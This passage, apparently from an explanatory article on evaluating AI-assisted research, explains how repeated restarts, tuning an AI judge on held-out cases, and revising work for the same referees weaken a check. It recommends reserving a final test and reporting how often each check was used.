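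*From Solvers to Research* (2026) describes such a sequence, in which a model screened 700 conjectures listed as open and experts then evaluated the results. It warns that screening, expert review and a proof checker support different claims. Experts may catch a wrong proof that the model passed, but they will miss a correct proof that it discarded unless they also review some of the rejects.

### How repeated use weakens a check

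Suppose a hidden test wrongly passes 5% of bad results. If a team restarts the search whenever a result fails the test, and every result is bad, the chance that at least one of 20 passes is about 64%. Restarting selects for results that pass, even if neither the people nor the models ever saw the test's contents.

Held-out cases also stop being a fair test once somebody uses them to choose a version or tune the judge. Wahi tuned a judge's prompt on 15 software projects until the judge's scores exactly matched the reference scores on 80% of them. On all 54 projects, only 51.9% matched. Part of this drop may come from a difference in the reference scores, because engineers had probably scored those 15 projects, while a model had scored the rest.

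Expert review also becomes less reliable if a team keeps revising a paper for the same referees, who may eventually approve a version that merely avoids their objections. Teams can limit this by saving one test for the final result, collecting new cases after each major decision, and reporting how often they used each check. A search can run the check for cap sets a million times without making it less reliable, because that check never accepts an invalid set.
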